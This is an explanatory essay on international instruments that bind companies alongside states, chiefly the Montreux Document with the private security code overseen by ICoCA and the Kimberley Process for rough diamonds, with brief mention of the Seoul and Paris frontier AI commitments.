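# International instruments that bind companies alongside states, from the Montreux Document and the Kimberley Process to the Seoul AI commitments

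## How an international instrument can bind a company

A hybrid instrument is an international commitment in which companies take on duties, or come directly under its rules, alongside states. Since the early 2000s, governments and companies have drawn up such instruments for fields in which private firms do much of the work: guarding convoys in war zones, trading rough diamonds, running online platforms and, most recently, building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Treaties fit these fields badly because the guard who opens fire at a checkpoint, or the engineer who releases a model, usually works for a company, whereas a treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and a state answers for breaking it.

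### Treaties reach companies through states

Vázquez (2005), in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law*, summarizes the traditional position in two propositions: the rules of international law address states, and only states are responsible for breaching them. Treaties can still address what companies do by requiring states to regulate it. The 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials, for example, requires each member state to make such bribery a crime in its own law, for companies as well as for people. A prosecutor can then charge a company under the national statute. If the state never passes one, the state, not the company, has breached the convention. Likewise, a government violates the convention against racial discrimination if it fails to prohibit discrimination by private employers, but an employer who discriminates does not violate the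 convention.

A treaty can be worded as a rule for companies but bind them only indirectly, through national law. The 1929 Warsaw Convention on air travel provides that "a carrier shall be liable". Vázquez reads this as an instruction to the courts of the member states, which have to apply the rule when a passenger sues. The airline has to pay because national law gives the treaty force. In the United Kingdom, a treaty has no effect on private parties until Parliament legislates. This matters to company directors, who must pursue their shareholders' interests within the law. Where an international duty is indirect, the law they have to obey is that of the countries in which they operate.

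A few international rules impose duties directly rather than through states. Vázquez lists those on war crimes, crimes against humanity and forced labour, along with European Union law if it counts as international. But after the Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunals tried the managers of companies, not the companies, because they had jurisdiction only over natural persons. Vázquez and *Corporate responsibility in public international law* both accept that states can go further and create duties for companies directly by treaty.

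States have mostly chosen not to bind companies directly. In August 2003 a United Nations human rights sub-commission approved norms for transnational corporations that were written as commands and provided for UN monitoring. Business groups objected that the norms would shift responsibility for human rights from governments to companies, and in April 2004 the parent commission set the text aside for further study.

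Vázquez attributes much of that outcome to the business lobby but thinks states have their own reason to resist. As long as only the state answers for a breach, it decides whether its nationals comply, and it can break a rule it has come to think is wrong. Direct duties with an effective international enforcer would remove that choice. Vázquez compares the step to the founding of the United States, when a central government that could command only the member states gained the power to command individuals. Without an effective enforcer, states would stay in control, but companies would probably disregard the duties.

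The indirect route has its own weakness because it depends on a willing and capable state. Some governments are corrupt, others may relax their rules to attract investment, and a company's home government has little reason to burden it for the benefit of people abroad. The argument over direct duties therefore continues. Alsudais (2026) proposes changing international law to recognise multinationals as "secondary limited subjects". *Band aids Don't Fix Bullet Holes*, a chapter on the negotiations for a UN treaty on business and human rights, treats enforcement as a bigger problem than who holds the duty.

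That seems right, and it shows that Vázquez's dilemma omits the options between an international court and no enforcement at all. Auditors, customs officers, and customers who cancel orders can also enforce rules. Vázquez mentions voluntary codes and consumer pressure but sets them aside, although hybrid instruments depend on such mechanisms.

### What counts as a hybrid instrument

According to *The Rise of Transnational Hybrid Authority*, a chapter on the power of technical standards, the concept of a "hybrid" "is rarely applied with any precision" and often serves as a default label for any mixture of public and private power. Two tests make it more exact. First, the company must accept a duty in its own name, or the instrument itself must contain the rule that the company's goods or conduct have to meet. Second, governments must sign the same text, run the scheme, or at least convene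 the signatories and have a role in what the companies promise.

The clearest case, and one of the newest, is a single text that heads of state and government and company chief executives signed on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text with the names of nine states and nine companies. It contains promises by "policy makers", by "developers of frontier models" and by both.

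The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society bodies as signatories, and describes the text as open to new endorsements. The declaration is not a treaty, which states join through formal acts, such as ratification, that fix who has consented and when. Its signatories are less clearly fixed. Sakana AI, a company on the Canadian list, is missing from the list that the Dutch government published a day later.

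Like most hybrid instruments, the Paris Declaration is soft law, meaning a written commitment that guides conduct but that no court can enforce as it stands. Soft law need not involve companies. The declaration of the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, which 91 countries and international organisations endorsed, is voluntary and non-binding, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. Soft law can also become binding over time. Supporters of the UN norms hoped the norms would grow into a treaty or custom, and one of their main drafters described the document as neither binding nor voluntary.

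In pure self-regulation, states make no commitments. Companies write the rules and supervise themselves, whether or not a government approves. Multi-stakeholder standards, which the Pacific Institute (2013) defines as rules that businesses, campaign groups and government representatives develop together, can involve state commitments or not. If officials helped draft a standard but had no further role, it is closer to self-regulation.

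A state and a company can also sign a contract, which gives the company firmer rights than any declaration does. According to a writer at the legal site Just Security, a foreign investor that contracts with a government is an equal partner, and the state needs its consent to change the contract. But such a contract covers only one deal, while a hybrid instrument sets a general standard, usually in public, for a whole class of companies.

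Two of the best-known instruments do not fit the definition neatly. One is the Montreux Document, which concerns private military and security companies in armed conflict but is open only to states and international organisations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its edition of *The Montreux Document* (2009), explains that companies cannot join because the aim was to recall the responsibility of states. The drafters consulted the industry and included a section on companies, but its wording follows the traditional model, in which companies must obey the humanitarian and human rights law "imposed upon them by applicable national law". By contrast, company staff must comply with applicable humanitarian law whatever their status, and directors may be liable for international crimes by staff under their effective control.

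By itself, the Montreux Document is an agreement among states about companies, so it fails the company-side test. It belongs with the hybrids because it became the basis for a code of conduct that security companies sign in their own names, and the two texts work together.

The Seoul commitments on frontier AI present the opposite difficulty, because only companies made them. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), calls them "voluntary commitments" and contains no promise by any state. Governments made separate commitments the next day, including one to work with companies on safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

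But governments did play a part in the Seoul commitments. Britain and South Korea "secured" them, in the words of the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, and announced them at a summit they hosted. The companies also agreed to take advice from their home governments, as appropriate, on how much risk is too much, and to share with them some details too sensitive to publish. Abbott and Snidal, in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, call states in this position "orchestrators", which steer and support voluntary standards without commanding anyone. On that basis, the Seoul commitments narrowly pass the state-side test. Someone who requires the same text to place duties on states could fairly class them as self-regulation.

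### Four senses of "binding"

The ICRC's *Montreux Document in a nutshell* says that the security companies' code "binds member companies" and that the Montreux Document is "not legally binding as such". Both statements can be true because "binding" has at least four senses.

A duty is legally binding when a court or regulator can enforce it as law, whether or not the person agreed to it. A speed limit, for example, binds every driver. Treaty rules on bribery bind a company in this way once a national legislature has put them into law.

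An international standard can bind a company through a contract. A company that signs a contract containing the standard agrees to follow it, and the other party can go to court if it doesn't. The contract doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it. The Montreux Document suggests that governments hiring security firms write standards on training, weapons and complaints into the contract and keep the right to end it.

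A conditional duty is one a company must meet to keep a benefit, such as membership of an association or access to a market. It is enforced by withdrawing the benefit rather than by suing, so its force depends on how much the company values what it would lose. The Kimberley Process for rough diamonds relies heavily on this kind of duty, since a trader without the right certificate cannot ship to the participating countries.

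Finally, an instrument can bind a company through its reputation, since a company that breaks a public promise can be criticised for it. The UN took a similar approach to business after the norms failed. According to a review of Markos Karavias's book *Corporate Obligations under International Law*, the UN Secretary-General's special representative assumed that human rights law did not yet bind companies and based their responsibilities on social expectations instead. Such expectations can be strong, but they work only if people find out about a breach and care about it.

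A single promise can bind in several of these senses, and can shift from one to another. Signatories of the Paris Declaration commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Today, reputation backs that promise. If a country's authorities turn such standards into law, compliance becomes a legal duty there, and the declaration adds little to it.

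### Five enforcement questions

Knowing the sense in which a duty binds does not reveal whether anything happens when a company ignores it. Five questions help to find out:

1. Is the duty specific? An outsider should be able to describe conduct that would clearly break it.
2. Does someone check it? A company's report on itself is weaker evidence than an inspection by someone else.
3. Can a body find a breach? Somebody needs the authority to declare that a named company broke the rule.
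4. Does a cost follow? It may be a fine, a lost contract, expulsion or lost customers.
5. Can outsiders read the record? This covers the reports, the complaints and the findings.

In an invented example, four governments and nine drone-delivery companies sign a Quiet Nights Pledge. Each company promises not to fly over homes between ten in the evening and six in the morning, and sends a yearly summary of its flights to a secretariat, which publishes it. The secretariat may "invite a dialogue" with any signatory. One of the governments grants depot permits only to companies that have signed.

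Suppose one company makes 300 night flights over a small town. The duty is specific enough that any resident with a clock can recognise a breach. The checking is poor because the company writes its own summary and nobody compares it with the flight logs, which outsiders cannot read. No institution can rule that the company broke the pledge, because the pledge provides only for a dialogue. The company would lose its permits only if it stopped being a signatory, and nobody has the power to remove it, so the permit rule does not penalise the breach. Despite its official signatures, the pledge binds this company only through its reputation, and only if the residents' own recordings reach a newspaper.

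Small changes to the text would alter the result. If the companies had to publish their flight logs, residents and journalists could check compliance, which the secretariat does not do. If a panel could suspend a signatory, and a suspended company lost its permits, the permit rule would start to matter. But if the drafters replaced the fixed hours with a promise to "minimise disturbance at night", the logs and the panel would lose most of their value, because nobody could use a log to prove a breach. The five questions therefore can't be added up into a score, because a "no" to the first can cancel a "yes" to all the others. They also measure whether anyone can enforce a pledge, not whether it does any good. A company could comply fully with the Quiet Nights Pledge and still disturb residents by sending out its whole fleet at five to ten, just before the restricted hours begin.

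### The instruments in brief

- The Montreux Document dates from September 2008, when 17 states agreed on it, and Switzerland's foreign ministry, the FDFA, on its page *The Montreux Document*, now counts 61 states and three international organisations as supporters.
- Private security companies sign the International Code of Conduct of 2010, which an association has overseen since 2013.
- The Kimberley Process, in force since 2003, has governments as its voting participants, while the diamond industry and civil society attend as observers.
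- Governments and online platforms made the Christchurch Call in 2019, pledging to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online.
- The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, of 2018, is open to states, companies and civil society.
- The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, also of 2018, has only technology companies as signatories, which makes it a useful comparison from the side of self-regulation.
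- Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and the list had grown to 20 by February 2025, when the British government last updated its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- Governments and AI companies signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026; its other name, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, invites confusion with the cyberspace text of 2018.

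## The Montreux Document and the code of conduct for private security firms

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater opened fire in Nisour Square, a busy junction in Baghdad, while supporting a US State Department convoy. Iraqi investigators counted 17 dead civilians. It was unclear which country's courts could try the guards. A 2004 order by the American-led occupation authority shielded contractors from Iraqi law for acts under their contracts. US military courts were unlikely to try the guards because they worked for diplomats, not the armed forces. The US statute on crimes by contractors abroad covered those working for departments other than Defense only if their work supported the Defense Department's mission, and defence lawyers argued that guarding diplomats did not.

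Prosecutors used that statute anyway to charge individual guards, but not Blackwater, over 14 of the deaths. A judge dismissed the case in 2009 because it relied on statements that the State Department had compelled the guards to make. An appeals court revived it, a jury convicted four men in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in December 2020.

### What the states agreed at Montreux

Switzerland and the ICRC had started work on rules for such companies in early 2006, well before the shootings. According to the FDFA, four intergovernmental meetings followed, and at the last, which ended in Montreux on 17 September 2008, every participating state accepted the text. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies (PMSCs)* names 17 participating states. They include the United States, which was the largest client for armed contractors,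 and Iraq and Afghanistan, where it used most of them.

The document gives states three roles. A contracting state hires the company, a territorial state is where the company works, and a home state is where it is registered or based. A state can have more than one role. At Nisour Square, the United States was both the contracting state and the home state, while Iraq was the territorial state.

Part one sets out what existing law requires of each. A contracting state keeps its duties under humanitarian law when it hires a company. Under customary law, it can also be responsible for what the company's staff do, for instance when they act on the state's instructions. The document creates no new duties, so a state that rejects it is still bound by existing law.

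Part two lists about 70 good practices, such as licensing companies, checking their past conduct and supervising their work. One addresses the problem raised by Nisour Square by encouraging contracting states to give their own courts jurisdiction over serious crimes that contractors commit abroad. But a state can support the document without following any of the good practices.

A government can join the Montreux Document simply by sending Switzerland a diplomatic note. DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises governments on overseeing security forces, supplies a template, which is a few lines long and expresses support without promising any change in the law. By 2013 there were 46 supporting states, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shadow Report Launch*, which announced a critical review of how those states had implemented the document. There are now 61. Since December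 2014 participants have also met in the Montreux Document Forum, where they exchange experience informally and national regulators have their own network, but the Forum does not inspect anyone.

National law is therefore uneven. In an account Swissinfo published, DCAF calls weak national regulation and accountability the biggest problem, and notes that the Montreux Document omits states whose citizens join companies based elsewhere. Even Switzerland had no federal rules for these companies when the British firm Aegis set up there in 2010. In the FDFA's *The Montreux Document is more relevant today*, a Swiss official recalls that the debate over Aegis helped prompt a national statute.

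### Why companies needed a code of their own

As a company, Blackwater could not have joined the Montreux Document. Clients also tend to hire armed guards in places where the local state is too weak to supervise them. A code that companies accept themselves can take effect without a regulator. It can also apply outside armed conflict, whereas the Montreux Document's title limits it to armed conflict.

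Work on the Code began in January 2009, within months of the Montreux Document, and ran until November 2010, when 58 companies signed. Buzatu (2015) gives an insider's account of the process in *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers*. The current text is the *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021), from ICoCA, the association that oversees it. Under paragraph 14, the Code creates no legal obligations beyond those that companies already have. However, companies must write the Code into their contracts with staff and subcontractors, so a guard who breaks it may be breaking an employment contract. Companies must also follow the Code when a client's contract leaves it out.

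The Code requires companies to make their guards take all reasonable steps to avoid using force, and use no more than is strictly necessary. Guards may fire at people only in self-defence, in defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. DCAF complains that neither the Code nor the Montreux Document explains how private guards should use force differently from police and soldiers. The Code's limit on firing is clear, but it closely follows the UN's 1990 principles for police and offers little guidance suited to a convoy guard who has a few seconds to judge an approaching car.

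The rules on detention are stricter. A company may guard, transport or question detainees only if a state has specifically contracted it to do so and its staff are trained in the relevant law. Otherwise, guards may hold someone only to defend against an imminent threat of violence or after an attack or crime against the company, its clients or their property. They must hand the person over to the authorities at the earliest opportunity.

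Under the Code, companies may not hire people under 18 for security work. They must check whether applicants who would carry weapons have relevant criminal convictions, a dishonourable discharge or a dismissal for breaking the Code's principles. Applicants must authorise access to their past employment records, including those from the military and police, and companies must keep their own personnel records for seven years.

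Each company must also have a grievance procedure that outsiders can use, and publish the details on a website. It must investigate complaints promptly and impartially, protect people who complain in good faith, and offer effective remedies. It must also keep enough money or insurance to pay the damages it can reasonably expect to owe.

The Code requires a company to hold an internal inquiry and write a report whenever a guard fires a weapon outside training. After a shooting like the one in Nisour Square, the report would record who was involved, who was hurt and what led up to it. But the report goes to the client, and to the authorities only where the law requires it. The company doesn't have to send it to ICoCA or publish it.

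### Three groups with a veto each

ICoCA's *Oversight Mechanism for Private Security Service Providers Begins Operations* (2013) announced the association's launch in Geneva on 19 September 2013, with 135 companies. Its members are divided into three "pillars" (governments, companies and civil society organisations), each with four of the 12 board seats. ICoCA's *The Articles of Association*, in a version that predates some membership categories, requires eight votes for a board decision, including at least two from each pillar. Three company directors can therefore block a decision against a company, even if the other nine directors support it. The same rule stops governments and companies from outvoting the civil society organisations.

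The government pillar is small. ICoCA's annual report for 2024–25 lists eight governments, 60 civil society organisations and 177 companies, and shows one government seat on the board as vacant (ICoCA, 2025). Panama joined in early 2026, according to the *ICoCA Newsletter January March 2026*, reproduced by Backer (2026). Most of the 61 states that support the Montreux Document have not joined ICoCA, the body that oversees companies.

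### One company's path through the system

A company can join the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) at three levels. Affiliates have no vote and no deadline for certification, though they must report and accept monitoring. Transitional Members promise to obtain certification by a fixed date. Certified Members already have it. Of the 177 companies in late 2025, 85 were certified, 22 were transitional and 70 were affiliates, so more than half were not yet certified. A year earlier, 67 of 157 companies were certified, according to ICoCA's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024).

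ICoCA checks a company's background before it joins. It certifies a Transitional Member based on a review of the company's policies and its promise to meet the remaining requirements. The certificate that ICoCA (2024) gave the Ugandan company NEC Security Services in August 2024 runs to the end of 2026. A company that misses its deadline loses its membership but may become an affiliate, which has no deadline.

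SGA obtained certification in the second quarter of 2022, according to ICoCA's *Membership Update April-June 2022* (2022). For certification, an outside body first audits the company against a standard that ICoCA recognises. ICoCA then issues its own certificate based on that audit and any further information it asks for.

Three standards matter most. PSC.1 is a 2012 American standard written by the security industry body ASIS International with support from the Defense Department. ISO 18788, published in 2015, is an international standard with much the same content, and ISO 28007 covers armed guards on ships. All three concern how a company manages itself. The auditor checks whether the company has assessed the risks of its work, including risks to the human rights of people nearby, and has procedures for force, weapons, vetting, training, incidents and complaints. The company must also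 review its own performance and correct faults. The auditor uses records and interviews to check that staff follow the procedures, but does not rule on whether a particular shooting was lawful.

A certificate also has a limited scope. ICoCA's (2021) certificate for Triple Canopy, a company in the same group as Blackwater's successor, lists PSC.1 as the standard and covers only services in Iraq, Kuwait and the United States.

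Companies now have more auditors to choose from. There were 15 approved certification bodies in June 2025, up from eight in 2023, according to that month's board minutes (ICoCA, 2026). Companies may also get more standards to choose from. In 2025 a company asked ICoCA to consider a Chinese national standard, GB/T 42675. According to minutes from ICoCA (2026), the standard overlaps with ISO 18788 by 95 per cent but replaces references to international law, and to bodies like ICoCA, with Chinese counterparts. The overlap figure is misleading because the replaced references are the ones that connect a company's procedures to the Code. The board did not have to decide on the standard at that meeting.

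Once certified, SGA had to assess its own performance every year. ICoCA's *2021 Company Self-Assessment* (2022) describes this as mandatory for all member and affiliate companies. ICoCA uses the answers internally and in discussions with each company, but they are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with what guards did. ICoCA also follows public reports, hears from its civil society members and makes site visits, according to its *Monitoring* page.

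In April 2024, UN human rights experts sent a communication alleging abuses at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, where an SGA subsidiary provides the private guards. ICoCA staff interviewed civil society groups, then spent three days at the mine that December, speaking to guards, managers, police and local people. ICoCA (2024) found no evidence that SGA was breaking the Code and no credible evidence implicating it in abuses. It reported that SGA's guards carried no weapons, withdrew from confrontations and called the police when intruders would not leave.

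The review did not cover the police. Two months earlier, Coumans (2024) had documented police violence in *Reported Violence against Indigenous Kuria by Mine Police*, written for the campaign group MiningWatch Canada after fieldwork in the area. Both accounts can be right, because SGA's guards may follow the Code while police officers, whom it does not cover, use force against villagers. ICoCA's finding is therefore some evidence about SGA, but rather little about whether the mine's security arrangements are safe for the people living around it. ICoCA gave its detailed report and recommendations to SGA and to Barrick, the mine's operator, and published only a two-page summary.

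The North Mara review came from monitoring, but a villager with a grievance against an SGA guard could also have complained to ICoCA. ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint* invites complaints from anyone who has suffered harm or has reason to believe that a breach has happened or is about to. The articles are narrower, requiring a specific allegation that would amount to a breach if true, and harm to at least one of the people complaining. ICoCA first directs the person to a suitable grievance procedure, which may be the company's own. If the person objects that the company's procedure is unfair or useless, ICoCA examines the objection. The board can then recommend mediation or corrective action, but it cannot order compensation.

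Suspension is the last step in this process. When the board decides that a company is not complying, it sets a deadline for correcting the problem, and it starts suspension proceedings if the company fails to take reasonable steps or acts in bad faith. The penalty is mainly for refusing to correct a breach rather than for the breach itself. The board can also terminate a company's membership when a human rights violation has no possible remedy, according to the minutes of a late 2023 board meeting (ICoCA, 2024).

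SGA faced none of this. Its new certificate from ICoCA (2025) covers Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda until September 2028.

### The enforcement record

ICoCA publishes yearly totals. The current table on its complaints and monitoring page shows 57 complaints since ICoCA began work, of which 23 were against members and 19 alleged a breach of the Code. The figures for earlier years come from its *member monitoring 2022 summary* (2023) and its tables for 2023 and 2024.

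| Year | Complaints | Alleging a breach | Against members | Terminations | All complaints to date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 43 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 48 |
| 2025 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 1 | 57 |

The rise in complaints in 2025 is probably smaller than it appears. ICoCA lists 14 complaints for the year, but the running total rose by only nine, and its annual report also gives nine. The figures for alleged breaches and for complaints against members show the same discrepancy of five. The 2025 row seems to count the five complaints from 2024 again, all of which were against members and alleged a breach. A newer table, which ICoCA labels 2026, repeats every 2025 figure.

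The terminations are harder to explain. ICoCA lists two possible grounds, failing to submit the annual self-assessment and failing to cooperate in good faith. One of the five terminations in 2022 was for lack of cooperation. The other four, and the single one in 2025, fall under neither. Unpaid fees may be the reason, since a factsheet by ICoCA (2020) makes timely payment a condition of membership. According to minutes published by ICoCA (2025), the secretariat told the board in 2024 that three companies were to receive termination letters, but the table for that year shows no terminations. The companies may have paid their fees, complied or resigned first.

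None of these tables includes company names. Comparing old and new membership lists would show which companies had left, but not whether ICoCA had expelled them or why. The public record therefore has no named case of suspension or expulsion to compare with the SGA case, in which ICoCA cleared the company.

Nine complaints in a year, across 177 companies working in 106 territories, could mean that abuses are rare. It could also mean that people who live near a guarded mine have never heard of ICoCA, which is based in Geneva, or are afraid to complain. Language may be another obstacle. Iraq has more member companies than any other country, but ICoCA's staff handle complaints in English, French, Spanish, Italian and German, and may ask a civil society member to help with other languages. Many complaints are about unpaid wages or broken employment contracts, which suggests that guards find the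 procedure more easily than the people they guard against. Two of the five complaints in 2024 concerned the use of force.

A rising total would be just as hard to interpret, since it might reflect worse conduct or better publicity. The figures do show that few people use the procedure and that companies very rarely lose their membership.

### The five questions applied

| Question | Montreux Document | Code and ICoCA |
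| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the duty specific? | The legal obligations are; the good practices are optional | Yes on firearms, detention and age; less so on privacy |
| Does someone check it? | No | Auditors do, and ICoCA makes some visits |
| Can a body find a breach? | No | Yes, the board |
| Does a cost follow? | Not under the document | Suspension or loss of membership, usually after a chance to correct |
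| Can outsiders read the record? | There is no compliance record | Yearly totals and a few summaries |

The Code does much better on paper, but two of its answers depend on things outside the text, and one of these is money. In 2024, ICoCA ran a deficit of about 266,000 Swiss francs, which cut its reserve by more than half, and spent only 77,000 francs on travel. In early 2025, it told its board that it was removing two secretariat posts (ICoCA, 2025). The number of companies to monitor grew by 20 between late 2024 and late 2025, and there is little sign that the capacity to visit them grew too. Companies' dues and joining fees supplied 39 per cent of ICoCA's income in 2024.

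How much expulsion harms a company depends on its clients. At the same meeting, ICoCA's director, Jamie Williamson, described the market as largely driven by regulators and clients. Losing membership hurts a company if an embassy or oil firm requires it in contracts, but has little effect if the company's clients care only about price.

### Wagner and other companies outside the association

The Wagner Group, the Russian force that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, never joined ICoCA and had no use for membership. Its clients were governments that wanted fighters and did not ask for ISO certification. Wagner could hardly have met the Code anyway, since the Code's limits on firearms rule out offensive combat. As DCAF notes, no international rule forbids private companies from taking a direct part in hostilities, so a client that wants this service can buy it from a company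 outside the system.

Russia does not support the Montreux Document either, but its absence matters less here because the obligations in part one come from treaties and customary law that already bind Russia. In June 2023, after Wagner's brief mutiny, Vladimir Putin said that the Russian state had fully financed the group, which strengthens the argument that Russia is responsible for what the group's fighters did. Holding Russia accountable would require a court with jurisdiction or other states willing to penalize it, and the Montreux Document provides neither.

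A binding treaty might close part of this gap, though a government that relies on a group like Wagner has an obvious reason not to ratify one. A UN working group is discussing a new instrument on private military and security companies. DCAF reports that at the April 2026 session, states worried that some proposals would conflict with their domestic law or existing international obligations. DCAF wants the instrument to build on the Montreux Document and the Code.

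### Drones and surveillance

The Code was written with armed guards in mind. Its definition of security services includes surveillance and operating weapons systems, and it requires companies to respect people's right against arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. But its detailed duties mostly concern weapons, detention and staff. A company must write an incident report when a guard fires a shot, but not when its drone films a village or its cameras misidentify a visitor.

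ICoCA and the foundation ICT4Peace produced a toolkit on the responsible use of technology. In March 2025, ICoCA brought companies, regulators and campaigners together to discuss surveillance tools, drones and AI. Participants called for stronger oversight, protection of personal data and new standards in the Code. In guidance written for ICoCA, a student research group at the Geneva Graduate Institute recommended that the Code explicitly cover drones and AI. The group also recommended that the definition of a security provider include technology companies that test military products in conflict zones while supplying aid to the warring parties.

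That wider definition would bring in companies that do not think of themselves as security firms and have no guards to certify. The existing standards would fit them poorly, and ICoCA would need staff who can examine software as well as weapons stores. So far, ICoCA has promised to develop indicators for its monitoring and to keep considering a revision of the Code. In February 2026, it discussed surveillance practices and responsible technology use in Abuja with Nigerian legislators and the agency that regulates private guards.

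## The Kimberley certificate for diamonds and how it is enforced

Governments in the Kimberley Process regulate diamond companies by controlling the trade in rough (uncut) diamonds. Mining firms and dealers don't sign a code like the one for security companies, but they can't lawfully export rough diamonds without a government certificate.

The scheme grew out of the civil wars of the 1990s, when the rebel movements UNITA in Angola and the Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone sold diamonds to pay for their wars. The UN Security Council banned trade in UNITA's stones in 1998, but rough diamonds are small, valuable and hard to trace, and dealers went on buying them. Investigations by two campaign groups, Global Witness in London and Partnership Africa Canada in Ottawa, exposed the trade. Both the industry and African states with legitimate mines feared a consumer boycott.

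Governments, companies and campaigners first met in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000. That December the UN General Assembly called for an international certification scheme. Ministers launched one at Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002, and it took effect on 1 January 2003.

### One parcel, from riverbed to customs office

Suppose a digger in Sierra Leone finds diamonds in a riverbed and sells them to a local dealer. An exporter buys them and ships a parcel of 500 carats (100 grams) to Antwerp.

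The founding text (Kimberley Process, 2017) commits Sierra Leone's government to internal controls that keep conflict diamonds out of its exports. An annex (*Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, 2008) recommends that the government license diggers, dealers and exporters. It also recommends making dealers keep daily records for five years, with the names and licence numbers of the people they trade with and the amount and value of the stones.

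The exporter takes the parcel to a government office, which may ask for a declaration that the stones are not conflict diamonds. The parcel travels in a tamper-resistant container with a certificate that officials have validated. The certificate lists a unique number, its dates of issue and expiry, the names of the exporter and importer, and the parcel's weight, value in US dollars and country of origin. The office should then email the main details to its counterpart in Antwerp.

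Belgian officials must require a valid certificate before they let the parcel in. The annex recommends that they check the seals, open the container and compare the stones with the paperwork. They must also confirm receipt to the office in Sierra Leone, giving the certificate number, the weight and the number of parcels. If Sierra Leone recorded 500 carats going out and Antwerp reports 700 coming in, someone has added stones or altered a document. Any country the parcel only passes through must ensure that nobody opens it.

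The scheme is weakest at the start of the supply chain, because nothing physically ties a stone to the mine it came from. If a dealer buys diamonds smuggled across the border and records them as local, every later step can be done correctly and the certificate will still be genuine. The Kimberley Process only recommends the measures that might catch the dealer, such as licences and daily records.

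The Kimberley certificate must state that the diamonds "have been handled in accordance with the provisions" of the scheme. This is a claim about procedure. AWDC's *The Kimberley Process*, a page from Antwerp's diamond trade body, goes further and describes the certificate as guaranteeing that diamonds are conflict-free.

Each government also designs its own certificate, so customs officers have to recognise dozens of formats. In 2024 the United Arab Emirates demonstrated a digital version with a QR code, according to GJEPC's *WDC Drives Digitisation in the Kimberley Process*. IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026) reported that India, as chair, still wanted governments to adopt digital certificates gradually and voluntarily.

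### The ban on outsiders and the WTO waiver

Participants promise not to trade rough diamonds with non-participants. The scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries, so a government outside it has few legal customers for its stones. Before the ban had legal cover, the trade news site IDEX Online reported that it was designed to push countries into joining.

The Kimberley ban on rough diamonds from non-participants was awkward under world trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally offer all other members the same conditions, and the ban covers even diamonds with no link to any war. Eleven countries therefore asked for a waiver. The first covered January 2003 to December 2006, according to IDEX Online. A WTO list (2020) includes an extension to the end of 2024, and Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) shows a request for another on the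 agenda of the WTO's General Council that December.

Some trade lawyers argue that the waiver was never necessary because trade law already contains exceptions that may cover the ban, especially since the Security Council has supported the scheme. If they are right, the ban could stay in place without a waiver, although an excluded country could challenge it more easily.

### How the rules reach a company, and where they stop

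The founding text is not a treaty, and most of its provisions use the word "should". It binds traders because governments have put it into national law, in some 80 countries according to IMPACT (2018), formerly Partnership Africa Canada. The participants have treated such laws as a condition of membership. In March 2004, for example, they suspended Lebanon because its president had not brought the necessary legislation into force. Governments also undertake to maintain penalties that are "dissuasive and proportional". A company that ships diamonds without a certificate is therefore breaking the law of its own country and could lose its trading licence. The closest the scheme comes to a blacklist is a provision in the annex that encourages governments to tell each other the names of convicted people and companies.

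The industry also has its own System of Warranties, which the World Diamond Council runs. A seller declares on the invoice that the diamonds come from legitimate sources and, to its knowledge, have not financed conflict. The buyer relies on that declaration when making its own to the next buyer. Under the founding text, independent auditors are to verify these warranties and the industry is to set penalties for false ones. The council launched a revised version in 2021 and gave companies until 21 September 2026 to adopt it. Nkomfe (2026) reported in *Diamond council reminds industry revised System of Warranties deadline is nearing* that the new declaration applies to rough stones, polished stones and jewellery.

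The warranty matters most after cutting, because the government certificate covers only diamonds that are unworked or have just been sawn, split or roughly shaped. India cuts and polishes more than 90 per cent of the world's diamonds, and it imported about 106 million carats of rough in 2025, so for most stones the certificate's coverage ends at an Indian workshop. A jeweller in New York who buys a polished stone receives the warranty as a sentence on the invoice, with no certificate number to look up.

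The record of a diamond's origin can also be lost earlier, when dealers in Dubai or Antwerp sort rough diamonds by size and quality, mix stones from several countries, and export them under a new certificate. A certificate has to name the country of origin only if all the stones in a parcel come from the same one, so the next importer knows which country shipped the parcel but may not know where the stones were mined. That makes an embargo on a single country hard to apply once its diamonds have reached a trading centre. The UAE's digital certificate can list several countries of mining origin, which would help if governments made the list compulsory and could verify it.

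### Statistics, visits and suspension

Participants agree to publish trade figures every quarter and production figures every six months. Analysts can then compare a country's production with its exports, or its recorded exports with the imports its customer records. The method depends on governments' own figures, and it detects large frauds better than small ones because nobody knows exactly how much thousands of riverbed diggers produce.

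The founding text allowed review missions only where there were credible signs of serious non-compliance and the government concerned consented. Reports went to a restricted part of the scheme's website, and everyone was supposed to keep compliance matters strictly confidential. In October 2003 the participants added voluntary peer review, in which teams from other governments, the industry and campaign groups visit a country to see how its controls work.

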